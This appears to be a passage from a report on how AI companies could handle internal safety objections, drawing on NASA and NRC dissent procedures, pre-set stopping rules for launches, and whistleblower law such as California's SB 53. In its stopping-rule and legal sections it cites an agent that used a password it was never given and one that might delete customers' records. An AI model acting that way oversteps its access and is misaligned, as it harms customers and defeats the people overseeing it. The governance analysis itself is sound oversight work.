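After the Columbia disaster, NASA strengthened its procedures for taking disagreements to senior managers. Staff can now file a Formal Dissent, which NASA called a Dissenting Opinion until 2020. NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023) defines it as a substantive disagreement with a decision that someone judges "not in the best interests of NASA" and important enough for higher-level managers to review promptly. The dissenter doesn't have to allege that anyone broke a rule.

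NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, a set of training slides, requires a dissenter to have a sound rationale, raise an issue that deserves a decision from above, and specifically ask NASA to record and resolve the dissent. "I would not do it that way, but I can live with it" doesn't qualify. Because dissenters must declare their dissent, managers can't mistake it for a passing remark. But the slides also warn that a dissent "is a big deal!", which may put off the people most likely to hint at an objection instead of stating it.

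Under NASA's procedure, when time allows, both sides write up the dispute together, stating the facts they agree on, their positions and what each recommends. Each side approves the document before it goes to the next manager. According to NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs*, the aim is to give decision-makers "timely access to all relevant facts and concerns". If Google had used this procedure for Bard in 2023, Jen Gennai could still have disagreed with her two reviewers, but she could not have sent the leaders a version without the reviewers' recommendation unless the reviewers approved it.

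A dissenter who loses can appeal as far as the Administrator, who runs the agency. Technical authorities, who are specialists in engineering, safety and health, guide the dissent through the process. In July 2025, more than 280 current and former employees used a letter of formal dissent to oppose what they called "rapid and wasteful changes" ordered by the White House, Flying magazine reported. They addressed the letter to the highest official the procedure could reach, but that official ranked below the people who had ordered the changes.

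The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees nuclear power plants, has two similar procedures. Staff can formally refuse to agree to a document before the agency issues it (non-concurrence). They can also file a differing professional opinion against a position the agency already holds. A panel then investigates, and a senior manager decides. The objector can suggest a member of the panel and appeal the result. NRC (2014) found that, of the agencies it looked at, only the NRC published summaries of these decisions, and that the NRC also releases key records if the objector asks.

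In 2013 Michael Peck, a former Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, filed an objection arguing that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that it could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. The NRC rejected the objection in 2014, then rejected an appeal. The case is unusually easy to study because readers can compare Peck's argument with the agency's reasons, which nobody can do for any launch at OpenAI.

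Many NRC staff don't trust the procedures, though. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* cites surveys in which only 15% were willing to raise a safety concern through a differing professional opinion, and 53% thought their co-workers would not use non-concurrence. The group campaigns for stricter nuclear safety, but the surveys are the NRC's own. In another NRC survey, described in the group's *Chillin’ at the NRC*, nearly a fifth of staff expected filing a differing opinion to harm their career.

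Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had reason to worry about filing formal objections. About three-quarters of surveyed staff who had filed one reported poor performance reviews afterwards, according to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014). In the same survey, 63% felt excluded from work activities, 25% thought they had missed promotions because they had objected, and 25% reported verbal abuse. Only 32% felt that the agency had fully considered their views before deciding. These are the objectors' own accounts, and some might have had poor reviews anyway, but the agency's inspector general substantiated several of the claims.

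Later that year, the NRC was pleased with the feedback from a survey of the 12 people who had filed differing professional opinions and still worked there. The survey left out anyone who had quit because of how the agency treated them, and with 12 people, one different answer changes a result by about 8 percentage points.

Renee Pedersen, who had managed both programmes, wrote a 100-page internal study of reprisals in January 2018, the month she retired. In *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, Lochbaum (2018) treats the study as proof that fear of reprisal had spread through the agency. Congress later required the NRC to report on how it was carrying out the resulting recommendations, and the NRC did so in its *Report to Congress on the Status of Addressing and Implementing the Recommendations*.

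It is uncertain whether these procedures change many decisions. NASA claims in its training slides that there are "numerous examples" in which a dissent led to improvements. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, found few public success stories when it compared federal agencies in *Stifling Dissent*. Some agencies only make sure that leaders hear a dissent, while others investigate the dispute and reach a conclusion. The second approach would have helped Alex Turner at Google, who spent April 2026 trying to get a yes or a no.

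### Rules fixed before the results

A stopping rule, set before anyone has seen the results, specifies which result will halt a launch. For the agent that used a password nobody had given it, the rule might be "Run 300 new tests. If it happens even once, we hold the launch." The engineer then only has to report a count, and the executive can't decide afterwards that one failure in 300 is good enough.

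The number of tests determines what a pass means. An agent that misuses passwords in a fraction r of its tasks passes 300 tests with probability

(1 − r)³⁰⁰

If the agent misuses a password in 1 of every 100 tasks, it has about a 5% chance of passing, so a pass is good evidence that the fault is rarer than that. But an agent that does so in 1 of every 1,000 tasks has a 74% chance of passing, and it would misuse a password about ten times a day if customers gave it 10,000 tasks daily. A company that needs a lower risk has to run more tests or lock the password store.

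The rule also has to limit how many times a test can be repeated. When a model fails, someone will suggest that the test equipment was at fault and ask for another batch. An agent with a fault rate of 1 in 200 has a 22% chance of passing a single batch of 300. If the company allows up to five batches and accepts the first pass, the chance rises to 72%.

Some evidence from medicine suggests that committing in advance changes what people conclude. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large heart-disease trials. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found that the treatment worked. By 2000, researchers had begun registering in advance which outcome they would measure, and only 2 of the 25 trials published later found a benefit. Other things also changed over those decades, including the quality of the treatments that new ones were compared with.

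Stopping rules can fail too. Staff may underplay a result that would trigger an automatic stop, as Karnofsky said of Anthropic's old commitments, and leaders can rewrite the rule, as Anthropic did. A rule can also cover only dangers that somebody has thought of, so it would not have helped the testers who found GPT-4o slightly off.

### Reasons for overruling

A leader who goes ahead despite an objection can write down why and attach the objection in its author's own words. For the password fault, the note might read:

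> I have read the engineer's warning, attached in full, and I am launching on Tuesday. I put the risk at 1 in 50, not 1 in 5, because we have cut off the agent's access to the password store. If the agent uses any password during the first month that it was not given, I will withdraw it the same day.

The engineer can check whether the access has been removed, and in a month everyone can check whether the prediction was right. They could not check a statement like "We considered all views carefully."

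The note explaining a launch decision should be written before the launch. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock's 1999 review of research on accountability found that people think more self-critically when they know in advance that they will have to explain a decision to an audience whose views they don't know. People who have to explain a decision they have already made tend to defend it.

NASA did much of this in public in 2006, before the shuttle Discovery flew. Its chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, opposed the launch because foam might again come off the fuel tank, and both recorded their reservations in the flight paperwork. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He explained that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle, and that waiting would squeeze the remaining flights into less time.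 Discovery returned safely, which doesn't prove he was right, but the record preserved both objections unsoftened, along with his reasons for overruling them.

A company has less incentive to keep a record of objections because a court may later order it to hand that record over. OpenAI has promised to justify the risks it accepts, but it could keep that promise without quoting anyone who disagreed.

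### Reporting lines at AI companies

AI companies have created reporting channels for employees whose managers don't act on their objections. OpenAI introduced a 24-hour Integrity Line for anonymous reports in April 2024, according to its page on its Raising Concerns Policy. The policy bans retaliation and protects employees' right to go to government agencies. It lists "AI Safety Concerns" separately from "Potential Misconduct" and explains separately how the company handles each, so an employee can report that a launch is dangerous without accusing anyone of wrongdoing.

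In November 2025 Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that it had a whistleblowing policy but had not made it public (*Indicator Whistleblowing policies*, 2025). Drew's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* reports that Anthropic has since changed its approach and that OpenAI followed with its own update. Anthropic's 2024 scaling policy let staff anonymously report suspected breaches of it to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Google's public code of conduct, which covers Google DeepMind, bans retaliation against workers who report possible violations of the code, company policies or the law. An employee who thinks a lawful launch is a mistake has no violation to report under either the scaling policy or Google's code.

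A company's ban on retaliation also depends on the company's willingness to apply it to itself. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, points out that such policies usually create no rights that a court would enforce, because standard American contracts let employers dismiss staff at will. AIWI adds that people who reported internally bring over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That figure doesn't show that internal reports are riskier than external ones, because most whistleblowers may have started by telling someone at work.

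In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three researchers after judging that they had broken its rules on information. The dispute over the dismissals centred on the fact that OpenAI had also written the rules and run the investigation. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argues that the dismissals show the danger of letting companies police themselves.

### What the law protects

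California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes some of these promises legally binding. Large developers must let certain employees report catastrophic risks anonymously. According to a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), the company must then update the employee every month on its investigation and response, and give its officers and directors a summary of reports and responses every quarter.

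Those updates would have helped the two employees who emailed OpenAI's executives about unmonitored tests. If they had used the anonymous channel and their warning had qualified, OpenAI would have had to update them every month, and directors might have learned of the warning before July. But a summary can weaken an objection, as the product lead's did, and the law doesn't require anyone to quote the original.

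The schedule is also too slow for a launch. If directors get summaries every 91 days and an engineer reports a fault a week before release, there is about an 8% chance that a summary will reach them before the release. The report may not stay anonymous either, since anyone who knows who ran the tests could identify the engineer from a mention of 4 failures in 60 runs.

Under California's SB 53, an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law is protected only if their job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI, a legal research institute, thinks this could cover anyone who works on information security or only a small safety team, and that a court may have to decide (*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*). Contractors, who do much of the testing, have no protection. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower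 Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing who qualifies.

The danger must also be enormous. The table compares SB 53 with the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025.

| | SB 53 (in force) | Federal bill (pending) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can report a danger that breaks no law | Employees responsible for the gravest risks | Current and former employees and contractors |
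| How serious the danger must be | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | A "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security |
| What the company must do with a report | Send monthly updates, and summaries to directors | Not retaliate |

LawAI notes that a risk of 49 deaths would not count as catastrophic under SB 53. It also thinks the maximum state fine for retaliation, $10,000, would hardly deter a company with revenue above $500 million, though an employee could also sue for damages.

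Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, prefer the federal standard because many of the worst AI risks aren't yet illegal. For example, they say it is unclear whether current law would have given any protection to someone who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in and warned the government.

Congress had not passed the bill by early November 2026. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley tried in late September to fast-track it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. In June, Grassley and Chris Coons had proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The defence bill's prospects became uncertain after the midterm elections, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook*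 (2026). Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends in early January will have to be reintroduced.

Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, could replace California's protections. Introduced in July, it would move state rules on the most powerful models to the federal level (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### When nobody has broken the law

These laws would give little protection to the engineer who wants to hold a launch because an agent might delete customers' records. Lost records fall far below California's threshold and probably wouldn't count as a danger to public safety under the federal bill. New York's general whistleblower law wouldn't cover them either, though it might protect someone who fears that a chatbot will feed a lonely user's delusions, since according to LawAI it covers a substantial danger to even one person's health.

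SB 53 offers one indirect route, because it requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, and any employee in California can report a company for breaking the law. If the framework promised to repeat every failed test before launch and the company skipped the repeats, the engineer who objected could report a legal violation. This protects employees better at companies that publish precise promises, so a company that fears such reports has a reason to keep its framework vague.

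Even the broadest of these laws protects the person who objects but doesn't regulate the decision they object to. A company could comply fully with SB 53 and send every update on time without an executive ever answering the engineer's request. OpenAI's policy lets the engineer raise the matter as a safety concern, but NASA's procedure also gives the dissenter a decision and a right of appeal. An AI company could adopt NASA's procedure without waiting for Congress, but it would have to add a deadline because the engineer needs the decision before next week's launch.
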